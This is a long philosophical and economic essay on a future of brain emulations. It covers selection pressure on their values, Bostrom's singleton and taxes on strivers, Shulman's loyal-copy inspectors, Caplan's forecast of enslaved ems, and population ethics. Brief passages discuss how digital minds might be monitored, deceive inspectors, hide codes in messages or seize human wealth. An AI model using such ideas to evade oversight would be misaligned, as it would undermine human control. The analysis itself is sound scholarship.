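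In his 2014 post, Alexander argued that fierce competition, combined with the power to edit minds, "necessarily" strips away whatever is not as productive as possible, including love, family, art and hobbies. This is a stronger claim than any Bostrom makes, and it leaves out how long the process might take. If laughing at jokes reduced a clan's growth by 1 percentage point a year, clans without humour would outnumber clans with it a thousand to one after about 690 years, starting from equal numbers. If it reduced growth by a hundredth of a point, that would take about 69,000 years. Hanson's em era would last for only one or two thousand years as ems experience it, so pleasures that slow growth this little might easily outlast it.

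Inheriting human traits would therefore give uploads a good start, and it would protect for a while the traits that barely reduced their productivity. It would not protect traits that reduced it a lot, such as a wish for long holidays, once somebody learned how to remove them.

### Could uploads put off the good things until later?

In the growth model, the hobbyists fall behind because they spend resources they could reinvest. They could reinvest everything, as the strivers do, and spend only when there was nothing left to acquire. In a world of a million units, each group would then end up with 500,000, and the hobbyists would have 500 times as much as if they had spent all along.

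Crawford discusses a version of this argument by the artificial intelligence researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote that "What natural selection selects for is patience." People who care about the distant future save more and take more care over who succeeds them, so their descendants should eventually have most of the influence. An agent who wants a galaxy full of happy people has as much reason to acquire resources first as one who wants a galaxy full of copies of himself. Selection for patience would therefore not put generous people at a disadvantage.

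Patient hobbyists would still need to remember what they were waiting to do, but this should take few resources. A spacecraft that can settle another star and build more spacecraft must already carry an enormous amount of information, and an instruction to create good lives later would add very little to it. Suppose that keeping their values reduces the hobbyists' growth rate by a thousandth, from 2 percent per period to 1.998 percent. They still end up with 49.7 percent of the million units. If it reduces their growth rate by a hundredth, they get about 47 percent.

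If the race for territory never ended, even the smallest handicap would ruin the hobbyists. But space is expanding, and most galaxies are already moving away too fast for anyone to reach, so there is a limit to what anyone can acquire. Once the race was over, the hobbyists' values would put them at little further disadvantage, and they could enjoy what they had won.

An upload who earns only a subsistence wage cannot follow this plan, because she has nothing left to invest. It would work for lenders, rich clans and biological humans with savings. The value of the long-run future would then depend on what those few owners wanted.

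Patient people can also want terrible things. Crawford's main objection is that religious and political fanatics often care a great deal about the distant future. In one of his examples, patient altruists start as 1 percent of the population with a growth rate of 1.5, fanatics start as 0.2 percent with a rate of 1.8, and everyone else has a rate of 1. The altruists' share rises to just over 20 percent after about eight periods and then falls. By the twentieth period, they are back to roughly 1 percent, and fanatics make up nearly all the rest.

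Crawford thinks it implausible that one fanatical group would always grow faster than the altruists, and just as implausible that the altruists would always grow faster than every fanatical group. Altruists may reason better and cooperate more easily, but fanatics are more willing to seize power and silence their opponents. Forethought makes a similar point, that patience may prevail over time without improving anyone's aims.

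The hobbyists' own values might also change while they wait. Bostrom expects that uploads could prevent nearly all copying errors by checking that each copy was identical before running it. Changes that come from learning, acquiring new abilities or exchanging modules would be much harder to predict. He suggests that an upload could give a trusted copy of herself the power to reverse any change she would not have approved of beforehand. That might work if the copy stayed the same and kept its authority. But a clan that had chosen its hardest workers for hundreds of generations might no longer contain anyone who wanted to stop.

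The strivers would also keep striving after the hobbyists stopped. If the hobbyists began to spend half of their income once the world was full, and the strivers could take over their resources as before, the hobbyists' share of the world would fall from half to a thousandth in about 690 periods, so their patience would only have delayed their defeat.

Patience would guarantee that uploads could keep what they value if their values stayed stable, their property was safe, and competition eventually ended. Physical limits may end the competition, but stable values and safe property require more than patience.

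### Would capable minds agree on what is good?

The remaining hope is that uploads, or whatever they become, would think better than we do and so come to agree about what is worth having. Forethought points out that we can hit even a very small target if we aim at it. Hardly any arrangement of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. In the same way, a good future might be one possibility among a vast number and still be likely, if most people with power agreed on what it was, were right, and cared enough to try to bring it about.

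People today agree on many things, including the value of health and wealth. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so this agreement may not last once everybody has plenty of both. People who keep reflecting may then come to value different things, which Alexander illustrates by comparing moral systems to railway lines that diverge. Uploads' values could diverge further than ours can, because uploads could alter their own minds as they reflect.

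Some of today's agreement may also be a response to pressure. In 1890, after years of pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a divine revelation and the church gave up polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Ems who needed work might similarly come to share their employers' values. Since most ems would be copies of so few people, they might agree more than we do, but they could all be making the same mistake.

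MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument covers both of the usual views about the nature of morality. If there are moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks, they may be so strange to us that people would not want to act on them after discovering them, or would avoid learning them. If what is good instead depends on what each person would want after careful thought, there is little reason to expect different people to want the same things. Carlsmith's two people who disagree about which pleasure is best might also disagree about which kinds of mind produce it with the fewest resources.

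A separate problem is that people may not care enough to act. Very rich people give away little of their money, though one might expect them to spend most of it on others once they had everything they wanted for themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6 percent of that income.

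Not everyone has to agree, though. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a very good future is most likely to come about through trade between people who have the right values and people who want different things. If one group cares only about the Milky Way and another would be happy with any other galaxies, they can agree on a division that gives both nearly everything they want. Such trade would help the hobbyists if the strivers wanted something the hobbyists could spare. It would help much less if both groups wanted as many resources as possible, or if some groups could extort concessions by threatening to do things that others find horrible.

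Considerations like these have led MacAskill to raise his estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, from less than 1 percent of what it could be to 5 to 10 percent. So he thinks agreement and trade can improve our prospects a good deal, but not nearly enough for us to rely on them.

Competition could also force uploads to give up things they all value. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that evolutionary forces, rather than human choice, might decide humanity's future. If a thousand clans of upload lawyers all believed that everyone should have one day off in seven, a clan that took the day off alone would still lose clients to the other 999, so each clan would keep working and regret it. Their agreement would protect the day off only if they could also trust one another to take it, and if no new clan appeared that cared only about work.

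### How much the three add up to

Inheritance, patience and agreement could all fail for the same reasons. Easy ways to edit minds would undo what uploads inherit, change the values of those who were waiting and allow people who once agreed to drift apart. A group of strivers who ignored other people's property would be a threat however human, patient or wise everybody else was. Suppose each of the three has an even chance of working. The chance that at least one works would be seven in eight if they were independent, but shared causes of failure lower it, and it would be only one in two if they always failed together.

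However, if Clara is sure that uploads would be conscious, she needs only the 29 percent chance of rich lives worked out earlier. Crawford thinks nobody has a principled way to assign precise probabilities to long-run outcomes, because too many unknown factors will affect them. If he is right, Clara cannot tell whether the chance is above 29 percent. She can still say that it would rise most if hobbyists could stop working without losing everything to those who never stop.

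## Whether rules could make an upload future acceptable

Someone may not know whether uploads would keep friendship, music and free time if left to themselves, but could still accept their world if institutions protected those things. Clara might approve of a future in which the law gives everybody some property and a day off, and reject the same future without that law. Bostrom asks which rules could provide this protection. He first argues that the fittest minds do not deserve to inherit the world just because they are fittest. A plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than the mammals, but that would not make the outcome good.

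### Preventing strivers or making hobbies pay

One remedy is to prevent strivers, who give up everything else in order to grow, from ever appearing. Checking copies for errors would not be enough, because minds also change as they learn, enhance themselves and meet new ideas. Bostrom thinks preventing all such changes might require a completely static society, with no personal experiments or social reorganisation, which he considers undesirable in itself. The remedy would also come too late, because some people alive today would upload if they could, copy themselves many times and happily forgo leisure to multiply faster. Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. He therefore gives prevention only a supporting role, for example through laws against building powerful artificial intelligences with goals hostile to human values.

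His other remedy lets strivers exist but changes which minds prosper. He denies that this would prop up the unfit, because laws and customs already help decide who prospers. A ban on outsourcing mental abilities would be crude and expensive, because many tasks are best done that way. He prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds, so that people outsource only where they gain most from it.

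Such a tax could work in the growth model, where the strivers' wealth grows at 2 percent per period and the hobbyists' at 1 percent. Suppose a government takes 5 percent of the strivers' income and gives it to the hobbyists, who invest it. If the hobbyists own a tenth of all wealth, the tax adds 0.9 percentage points to their growth rate and subtracts 0.1 from the strivers', so both groups grow at 1.9 percent. If the hobbyists' share falls below a tenth, the same tax gives them more per unit of wealth, and they grow faster than the strivers until they own a tenth again. In this model, the share they keep is always twice the tax rate.

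Bostrom does not want to tax strivers out of existence, because many would be harmless or useful. He cares about the total amount that eudaemonic minds own. Property-owning robots with no feelings could reduce the hobbyists' share of total wealth and still make the hobbyists richer.

### Why a free market might not protect them

Bostrom doubts that a market would protect hobbyists, even though people can already spend their own money on hobbies and nobody today sees a special need to tax investment to increase enjoyment. One reason is that property is never perfectly safe. Strivers who became powerful enough could rob the hobbyists in a coup or lobby for laws that favoured strivers. Even perfect enforcement of property rights would protect only what people already own, and strivers could be the first to claim the rest of space. Preferences may also change. If a few hobbyists in each generation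 turn into strivers and fewer strivers turn back, the hobbyists will disappear even if nobody steals from them.

His other reason is that a lasting population of hobbyists is a public good, which benefits people whether or not they pay for it. Suppose a million uploads each value the survival of such a population at $100, and a fund could ensure it for $10 from each. Together they would pay $10 million for something worth $100 million to them. But one upload's $10 pays for only a millionth of the project, which is worth a hundredth of a cent to her, so nobody will pay if each considers only her own interest.

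Governments have dealt with many problems of this kind. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *Liberalism Forever* that markets and democratic government, suitably adapted, are the best way to manage the far future. They compare today's pessimists to Marx, who saw real pressures on wages but wrongly predicted a crisis because he could not foresee how liberal societies would respond, including by breaking up Standard Oil and building welfare states.

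The comparison with Marx is less reassuring about uploads than about most new technologies, because uploads could multiply as fast as the economy grows and hold wages down. Goldstein and Salib accept that liberal institutions may need radical changes, and that easily copied voters could break them. They think we can leave many of the details to institutions that correct their own mistakes. That is sensible if mistakes come slowly enough to correct, but they may come too fast in Hanson's em economy, which doubles every few weeks.

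### Why Bostrom wants a singleton

If one country taxes strivers and its neighbour does not, the neighbour grows faster, and the competition that the tax suppressed within the country returns between countries. Bostrom adds that a country that foresaw this might abandon its hobbies long before anyone overran it. He concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could keep such rules in place, because it would have no outside competitors.

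How soon the taxing country falls behind depends on how much it protects. The table extends the growth model to a rival country that starts equally rich and has only untaxed strivers.

| Share kept for hobbyists | Tax on strivers' income | Growth per period | Periods until the rival is 1,000 times richer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 1.5% | 1,400 |
| 10% | 5% | 1.9% | 6,900 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 1.9999% | 6.9 million |

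A country that wanted to reserve half its wealth for hobbyists would need a singleton fairly soon, but if it reserved only a ten-thousandth, it could do without one for a very long time, provided its rival left it alone.

Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, and a shared moral code that includes the means to enforce it. A singleton could interfere very little with most people's lives.

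Assadi writes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that, like world government and strong coordination among many powers, a strong defensive advantage could stop competitive pressure. A small country that could hold off a neighbour a thousand times richer would survive falling behind. But defence would not recover the resources the neighbour had claimed elsewhere, which Bostrom counts as most of the loss.

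Bostrom also considers what would happen if nobody planned a singleton and the two types fought over resources. The hobbyists would not necessarily lose. Uploads might be able to prove that they had permanently committed to an alliance, perhaps by letting others scan their minds, and rival coalitions would bargain for their support. Hobbyists who joined the winning side on good terms could then be safe forever. But the winning alliance would be a kind of singleton, and Bostrom would rather reach one without a war.

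### Loyal copies as inspectors

Governments find it hard to agree on a world order because none can be sure that the others will keep their promises. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests that uploads could make agreement easier. A superorganism, as he uses the term, is a group of related emulations, each willing to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims. The group saves one member's mind when she is rested and loyal, tests the saved state thoroughly, and runs as many copies as it needs. It replaces each copy with a fresh one after a short period of work, before the copy's values have time to change.

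Two countries that distrust each other could use such copies to police a treaty. Each would contribute inspectors to joint teams, which would check everyone in both countries for violations. Every inspector could raise the alarm independently. To protect each country's secrets, messages would be public and too short to hide codes, and the inspectors would regularly return to their saved states. Shulman thinks that enough such agreements could together create a singleton. The same copies could staff an army and a police force, with one officer for every resident. He warns that they could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny equally well.

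Shulman also expects competition to favour superorganisms whether or not anyone wants them as inspectors. Superorganisms, the groups most able to enforce a treaty, might also be the most willing to start a war. In Shulman's example, each of two powers could destroy the other in a surprise attack, but the attacker would lose 90 percent of its own population. Ordinary people would refuse to attack, but a superorganism that deletes and replaces its members every day might accept the loss and rebuild with what it captured.

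Hanson disputes this in *Shulman On Superorgs*. Teams and firms share values much more closely than nations do, and he takes this as evidence that shared values are hard to maintain in large groups. Copies that adapt to different jobs may be impossible to merge back into one mind, so a group that keeps restarting from one saved state would give up a lot of innovation. He thinks that ordinary property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the gains Shulman describes. An em could agree before she was copied that her life would end when she could no longer pay for it, and she would not need to be devoted to anyone. He grants only that em organisations might be somewhat larger than ours.

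These objections are strong against the claim that superorganisms would take over the economy, but weaker against the use of loyal copies as inspectors, because inspectors all do much the same job and their main qualification is that they do not change. Hanson's point about innovation still matters, since an inspector who returns to the same state every evening cannot learn from what she saw that day. Someone who found a way to deceive her once could do it again until her superiors trained a new version.

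### When world government is the greater danger

A world government would reduce many large risks. The online essay *Singleton* lists nuclear war, pandemics and dangerous technologies among them, but excludes the risk of a stable tyranny with modern surveillance, which would itself be a catastrophe for humanity's future. Bostrom acknowledges the same danger and says that even if only a singleton could save what we value, whether anyone should promote one now is a separate question.

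Uploading would make a tyranny harder to outlive. A post at Econlib (2005) described movement towards world government as the great political danger, and anything that helps to solve the problem of succession as the great technological danger. A dictator's heirs are often weaker than he was or want something else, but an uploaded dictator need not die. He could also restore an earlier copy of himself if his views began to soften.

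Hanson had told Goertzel that a world government would be riskier than the value change it was meant to stop. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he asks whether such a government would also decay over time, and whether keeping it simple would help. He notes that large software systems become so tangled that their owners eventually discard them, old firms grow slowly, and empires fall. He gives no firm answer, and his comparisons leave room for doubt, since fallen empires usually had neighbours and a world government would have none. If a world government did decay, the rules it enforced to protect hobbyists would decay too.

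In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson worries about a world government that works well. He thinks current kinds of government would probably fail to manage a whole world for long, but a better kind might succeed. One candidate is futarchy, his own proposal that voters choose measurable goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. A world futarchy with the goals of preserving itself and pleasing its residents might be very good at suppressing rivals while the population shrank comfortably towards extinction. But Hanson also thinks that a futarchy with a long-term goal incompatible with collapse might prevent collapse. His objection is therefore partly to the goals such a government might have, and Bostrom's proposal needs a government that is competent and has the right goals.

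### Sharing with the people who came first

Rules could also divide resources between biological humans and digital minds. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that digital minds could get far more well-being than humans from the same resources, because they could need few resources to live, run fast and perhaps feel more pleasure. They compare three policies: giving everything to humans, giving everything to these digital minds, and giving 99.99 percent to the digital minds and 0.01 percent to humans. Someone who adds up welfare would rate the split about 99.99 percent as good as giving the digital minds everything. Shulman and Bostrom think the split may also be more than 90 percent as good as giving humans everything, from an ordinary human point of view.

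The second figure is possible because extra wealth matters less to people who are already rich. Suppose that each tenfold increase in wealth is worth the same to a human, and that all the resources of the future would make humans 10⁴⁰ times richer than now. A ten-thousandth of those resources would make them 10³⁶ times richer. They would get 36 of the 40 tenfold increases, or 90 percent of the benefit. If total wealth grew only a millionfold, the same share would give them two of the six increases, or a third of the benefit. The bargain is therefore much better for humans if the future is enormously rich.

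The split also looks good to both sides before they know who will win. If the alternative is an even chance that either side takes everything, each side can expect half of what it wants. The split gives humans 90 percent of what they want and the digital minds nearly all of what they want.

The bargain would be harder to keep afterwards, because with an equal basic income and one vote each, digital minds could copy themselves until they exhausted the budget and outvoted everyone else. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that parents might have to post a bond for each new mind's needs, or that people who copied themselves might have to share their own vote with the copies. They ask whether we would accept such rules for humans who could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste. We probably would, so the rules need not discriminate against digital minds.

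Shulman and Bostrom also suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to honour the bargain. They defend shaping those minds' wishes by arguing that a programmer must give a new machine some preferences anyway, and may be able to avoid inner conflict. Both defences are weaker for uploads. A copied lawyer already has preferences, and editing them to make her loyal to biological humans would override what she wanted.

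The split also doesn't settle what kind of minds the other 99.99 percent would support. Shulman and Bostrom assume that these minds would have excellent lives. If it went to drudges instead, humans would still have their share, but Clara would see almost no value in the rest.

### How likely the rules are to be made and to last

Clara's conditional approval is approval by forecast, but she now has to predict institutions rather than the habits of uploads. Suppose she values the future at 0.9 with good rules that last and at 0.059 without them, as in her agnostic forecast. She then needs about a 29 percent chance of such rules to reach her threshold of 0.3. If she gives an even chance that somebody creates a power strong enough to enforce rules, a 70 percent chance that it then has good aims, and an 80 percent chance that it lasts, the combined chance is 28 percent, so she would narrowly reject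 the future even though she thought no single step was likely to fail.

Bostrom and Hanson disagree less about whether a world government will form than their dispute suggests. Bostrom sees a long trend towards political integration, and Hanson thinks a world government is likely eventually because people are so eager to decide their future together. But Shulman points out that a singleton would have to form before colonists scattered through space, and that competition might already have changed the values of the uploads who formed it. He therefore recommends choosing and testing the first emulations very carefully.

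Making the rules last may be the hardest condition to meet. If they had a 0.1 percent chance of failing each year, they would have about a 37 percent chance of surviving for 1,000 years and less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving for 10,000. If the annual risk began at 0.1 percent but halved every century, they would have about an 82 percent chance of lasting indefinitely. In Bostrom's plan for space colonies, the chance of defection would also keep falling towards zero, because every colony would want to obey the basic laws and to pass on that wish, and its checks on new minds would become stricter as technology improved.

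David could accept much weaker rules. He already approves of this future under the agnostic forecast, and a rule that kept workers conscious and willing would protect most of what he values, even if it gave them no time off.

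## Whether the lives of uploads would count as good

David gives a score of 0.8 to a world where uploads willingly do drudgery, on a scale where a world of rich lives scores 1. To defend that score, he has to believe that software can feel, that uploads who want to go on living have good lives, and that adding a great many modestly good lives makes the world better.

Some standards are broader than David's. *Morally valuable post-human futures?* considers the idea that any mind is happy when it gets what it seeks. A paperclip maximiser would then be happy in a universe full of paperclips, and an electrical switch with positions labelled "pleasure" and "pain" would, in a sense, be happy whenever somebody set it to "pleasure". Hardly anyone cares about the switch, so the essay recommends valuing other minds only as far as their experience resembles ours. Ems would do well by that standard at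 first, and worse as selection changed them. A commenter replied that a species without love or humour could use the same rule to dismiss human life, and would be wrong. David's standard avoids both difficulties because it depends on whether an upload has experiences and whether her life goes well for her, not on whether her life resembles his.

### Would an upload feel anything?

In a talk about his book, Hanson said he would ignore whether an em is conscious or "just an empty machine", because people had neglected the question of what would actually happen. A forecast of wages can leave out consciousness, but a judgement of the em world has to consider it, because trillions of additional ems would add nothing of value if none of them were conscious.

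The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that a faithful copy of a brain would be conscious. Imagine that surgeons replace one of a woman's neurons with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did. They then replace the rest one by one, until her whole brain is silicon. Her behavior never changes, because each chip does the job of the neuron it replaced.

If she feels nothing at the end, her experience must have either stopped suddenly or faded. If it stopped suddenly, one cell among tens of billions made the difference between a full mental life and none. If it faded, then halfway through she would look at a bright red shirt, experience only a faint pink, and sincerely insist that she saw bright red. Though attentive and reasonable, she would be wrong about nearly everything she felt. Chalmers doesn't claim to have proved either case impossible, but he thinks both are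 very unlikely and concludes that she would stay conscious.

The philosopher John Searle imagined the same operation going badly. As the chips go in, the patient finds she is losing her sight. The doctors hold up something red and ask what she sees. She wants to shout that she is going blind, but hears her own voice calmly report a red object. Searle thought that brains produce consciousness through their particular biology. In his view, a program that copies the pattern of brain activity need not produce consciousness, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet.

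The silent panic of Searle's patient is hard to explain. Each chip does just what the neuron would have done, so nothing in her head has changed that could correspond to the new thought "I am going blind". Searle could say instead that she notices nothing, but then she is mistaken about her own experience, which is Chalmers's second possibility.

Chalmers's argument leaves a gap for ems because it starts with chips wired together like neurons, whereas an em would probably be software on an ordinary computer. According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another. Its supporters hold that a machine physically wired like a brain could be conscious, while a conventional computer running a perfect simulation of the same brain would feel almost nothing. If this controversial theory is right,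 the worth of an em society could depend on its hardware, and employers would have no commercial reason to choose hardware that made ems conscious.

Someone might also try to remove consciousness from ems who had it. Under a review of *The Age of Em* on Econlib, a commenter suggested keeping the intellect and removing the self-awareness, so that nobody would need to motivate ems or fear them. Hanson answered that nobody knows of a part of the brain that produces self-awareness and could be removed without damaging the rest. His answer is reassuring about the first ems, but less so about the Mindless Outsourcers that Bostrom imagines arising much later.

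### Caplan's approval

Bryan Caplan, who thought human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, hopes the em era comes. He thinks that it is astronomically unlikely and that ems would not be conscious.

Caplan expects most ems to be "effectively slaves with little human personality." He argues that the law would not protect ems because most people feel little sympathy for anything that is not human. Humans would decide what circumstances the copies woke up in and whose brains to copy, so they could pick docile people. Employers today treat workers well partly because they do not know what each worker can do. With ems, employers could run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, see how much they achieved, and threaten every other copy with terrible pain if it achieved less. Caplan calls this "a great outcome". He thinks humans would be safe and fabulously rich, and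 ems would suffer no more than paper in a shredder.

Hanson and Caplan thus approve of similar worlds, Hanson because he thinks the ems' lives count and Caplan because he thinks they do not. If ems turned out to be conscious, Hanson's case would be stronger, provided they were treated well, but the outcome Caplan considers great would be an atrocity.

Caplan therefore needs to be extremely confident that ems are not conscious. Suppose that enslaving ems benefits each of ten billion humans by as much as it would harm each of ten trillion ems if they were conscious. If we add up welfare, the expected harm exceeds the benefit once the chance that ems are conscious is above one in a thousand. A commenter asked Caplan why something that could replace a human mind at any task would conveniently lack consciousness. The question is fair, because the employers in his scenario rely on ems behaving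 exactly as they would if they felt pain.

Humans' safety is also uncertain. Caplan calculated that if each generation of ems had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human wealth, the risk would be about 40 percent per calendar year, because so many em generations pass in that time. He dismisses the danger only because he expects ems to be docile.

Hanson disputes the forecast of slavery. In an exchange on Econlib (2016), he argued that threats of pain help mainly with routine physical labour, and that nobody motivates the few hundred most productive people alive today by hurting them. Caplan replied that research on motivation covers workers who are free to quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, feared execution, and built the bomb quickly. Peter McCluskey, a commenter, doubted that owners could supervise such slaves, since an owner who checked on his ems once a day would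 see them once every three or four years of their lives.

Caplan's argument also partly undermines itself. If employers can fill their offices with people who love to work and never complain, they have little need to torture anyone. Whether workers are willing or coerced matters a great deal to David, because his 0.8 is for willing workers. Work under threat of torture would score far lower, probably below zero.

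### Does wanting to live show that a life is good?

Hanson thinks uploads' lives would be worth living largely because the uploads would think so. In his 1994 essay, he wrote that a falling income per copy would not be bad from the uploads' point of view, because they would show by choosing to copy themselves that they preferred many poorer copies to a single richer one. He compared this to parents giving up money and leisure to have children.

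We normally trust this kind of evidence. If a friend with a hard job tells us she is glad to be alive, we believe her, partly because we think she would say something else if she were miserable. Among ems, that assumption could fail. The same essay predicts that falling wages would favour people "who value life even when life is hard." Uploads who would rather stop than live badly would leave few copies, so after many rounds of copying, nearly everyone left would want to live, whether or not their lives were good.

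Suppose we start with a 50 percent probability that a person's life is good. Among ordinary people, perhaps 95 percent of those with good lives and 40 percent of those with bad lives want to go on living. Learning that a person wants to go on living then raises the probability that her life is good to about 70 percent. Among heavily selected ems, the figures might be 99.9 percent and 99 percent, so learning the same thing about an em would leave the probability at almost exactly 50 percent.

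Why somebody wants to live also matters. *My attitude towards death* (2022) distinguishes between fearing death and loving life, which feel very different. Selection would favour either motive, since an em who worked because she dreaded deletion would last as long as one who enjoyed every hour, and both would say they wanted to live.

A person can sincerely want to go on living without judging that their life was worth starting. In the 2012 discussion of Hanson's scenario, a middle-aged translator could not decide whether the good in 56 years of life had outweighed the bad. The translator did not want to die, and had a husband, a cat and a holiday to look forward to, but saw no reason for anyone to create another person to live the same life.

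The decision to make a copy might be better evidence, because Hanson's lawyer agrees only if she expects the copy to find life worth living, and she judges this before selection has changed her much. But a participant in *Superintelligence 18* pointed out that some people would agree to copying with almost no assurances, because they don't identify with their copies and so don't care much what happens to them. These people would copy themselves more readily than the lawyer, so selection would favour people who care little about their copies' welfare as well as people who are content.

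A defender of Hanson can answer that evolution selected humans for wanting to live too. If that made our wish to live worthless as evidence, we could not trust our opinion of our own lives either. The defender is right that selection alone does not discredit a preference. But a wish to live is evidence of a good life only if it responds to how life is going. The human wish does respond, since people in severe, incurable pain are more likely than others to want to die, so it is some evidence that a person's life is good. If an em wished to live just as much in agony as in comfort, its wish would not help us judge whether its life was good.

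Other evidence about whether ems would be happy is mixed. The summary of Bostrom's views in *Superintelligence 18* leaves open whether they would be happy working all the time. Selection would probably favour people who like work, and ems would not suffer injuries, but happiness might not help anyone work harder. In the same discussion, Hanson cited the ems' comfort to show that being poor is not like being a slave. Another participant replied that the benefit of comfort is limited, and that competition would remove any luxury that distracted ems from work.

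So David should not rely on what the millionth copy says about her life. He would learn more from the first few copies, before selection had changed them, especially if they could compare a week of em work with a week of ordinary life and choose which to repeat.

### Deleting copies

In *Malthusian copying* (2012), Armstrong was less troubled by spurs, who agree in advance to end, than by ems who want to live but cannot afford to. Their expected wage would only just cover the cost of their hardware, so their actual income would sometimes fall short. Ems without savings would then die, which Armstrong called "mass death".

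Suppose that each month one em in a hundred falls short of what it needs to survive. In a population of a trillion, ten billion ems who wanted to live would die every month, and each em would have about a 37 percent chance of lasting a hundred months.

Ems could prevent many of these deaths by pooling their earnings. In a clan of a thousand, members who had a good month could cover those who had a bad one, at little cost to anyone. Pooling would fail if a slump hit the whole clan at once, but an em could also save money by running more slowly. If running costs fall in proportion to speed, the lawyer whose hardware costs $10,000 a year could run at a thousandth of her usual speed for $10 a year. Hanson expects many ems to retire this way. Competition would still work against these arrangements, because an employer could avoid even that $10 by deleting ems who failed.

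When Armstrong objected to so much death, Hanson replied that any competitive world has a lot of death if we define it broadly and look on a large enough scale. He added that individuals need not often feel terror at the prospect of dying, because terror depends much more on how they think about death.

In his 1994 essay, Hanson wrote that a copy who runs out of money and loses her brain and body could think of this as death. Or she could compare it to a party where she got too drunk to remember anything, so that "she" lost only her experiences since the last copying. Hanson expected evolution to favour the second attitude, since people who held it would take risks that were beneficial on average. Two decades later, in *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, he used the comparison again and predicted that short-lived copies would adopt the second attitude because it would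 help them get along.

That explains why ems would be calm, but it gives us no reason to think they would be right, since an attitude that spreads because it is useful would spread just as well if it were false. IEET's *Paradiso and Inferno in Robin Hanson's 'The Age of EM'* praises the ems' relaxed view of "local" death and suggests that people adopt it now. That would be a mistake for us, because we have no other copies to carry on.

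The comparison with a party is fairly convincing for a spur. The drinker loses an evening but wakes up the next day, and when a spur ends after an hour, someone almost identical carries on. The comparison is much less convincing for an em who separated from her clan forty years ago. Her relatives do not remember her friends or her work, so if she dies, forty years of memories disappear. *Morally valuable post-human futures?* treats identity as a matter of degree, so that someone is more nearly the same person she was five minutes ago than the person she was five years ago. On that view, the loss when a copy ends grows with the time since she last shared a mind with a survivor. Hanson's reply therefore answers worries about spurs much better than it answers Armstrong's objection, in which the victims may have lived separate lives for years.

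### Counting many modest lives

Suppose uploads are conscious and their lives are barely good. Whether a world full of them is better than a smaller, happier one depends on how we combine different people's welfare. The total view adds it up. The average view divides the total by the number of people. A critical-level view sets a threshold above zero and adds up how far each life is above or below it. The table compares one billion lives at a welfare of 100 with one trillion lives at a welfare of 1. Zero is a life just not worth living, and the critical level is 2.

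| View | One billion lives at 100 | One trillion lives at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
| Average | 100 | 1 |
| Critical level of 2 | 98 billion | −1 trillion |

On the total view, the larger population is ten times better. On the other two views it is much worse, and on the critical-level view it is worse than having nobody.

On the total view, which ranks populations by the sum of their welfare, for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. The philosopher Derek Parfit made this problem famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and called it the Repugnant Conclusion. Many philosophers have rejected the total view because of it.

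Some philosophers accept the conclusion. Torbjörn Tännsjö argues that most comfortable people today live closer to zero than they suppose, so the larger population might have lives like ours. Michael Huemer argues that our intuitions about enormous numbers are unreliable, and that premises that are hard to deny lead to the conclusion anyway. With the table's numbers, his argument starts from a billion people at 100. If they all rise to 101 and a trillion people are added at 0.5, the original people are better off and the added people have lives worth living, so this seems an improvement. If everyone then has a welfare of 1 instead, the total rises from 601 billion to 1,001 billion, the average rises too, and all are equal, so this seems a further improvement. The resulting population of just over a trillion people at 1 must therefore be better than the billion at 100.

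Hanson's comparison of worlds with and without ems resembles the first step, since it adds ems and takes nothing from humans. Someone who wants to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion would most naturally reject that step, and the other two views in the table imply that it makes things worse. If a trillion ems at 1 join a billion humans at 100, the average falls from 100 to about 1.1, and the critical-level sum falls from 98 billion to −902 billion. A defender of either view has to explain why adding the ems is bad when every human has as much as before and every em is glad to exist.

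The critical-level view also has an ugly implication. Adding a trillion ems with a welfare of 1 each subtracts 1 trillion from the sum, while adding a billion people in agony, at −900 each, subtracts only 902 billion. A supporter of the view must therefore prefer to add the people in agony.

The critical-level view's verdict on ems depends heavily on how good their lives are, which nobody knows. If em lives are worth 3 instead of 1, each adds one unit to the critical-level sum instead of subtracting one. If the beautiful surroundings and absence of pain that Hanson describes bring an em's welfare to 10, a trillion ems add 8 trillion. David could therefore approve of the em world without accepting the Repugnant Conclusion, as long as he thinks a contented drudge's life is well above the critical level.

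Hanson sympathizes with the people who might exist. When a participant in *Superintelligence 18* told him that technology could soon give everyone abundance, he replied that this would require strict limits on population, and so would mean abundance for those already alive and "the worse poverty possible for the not-yet-existing." But someone who never exists is not poor, because she has no unmet needs. If her absence is a loss, it is because her life would have added something good to the world, which is the claim in dispute.

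Yudkowsky cares more about proportions. In *For The People Who Are Still Alive*, he writes that he does not want more versions of himself to exist, but wants as many as possible of those who do exist to be happy. He asks whether, if one baby in a thousand were born into an unhappy region, the happy regions should have ten times as many babies with a tenth of the quality of life. That would reduce the unhappy share to about one in ten thousand without helping any unhappy child, so a standard based only on proportions is also open to objection.

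All these sums count each copy as a separate person, which some people reject. *3. Uploading* proposes that all copies of one human should share one vote and one unit of moral worth. If a trillion ems came from a thousand humans, they would count as a thousand people and would barely change any of the totals above. Sharing a vote makes sense, but sharing moral worth implies that torturing a million copies of one woman is no worse than torturing her once.

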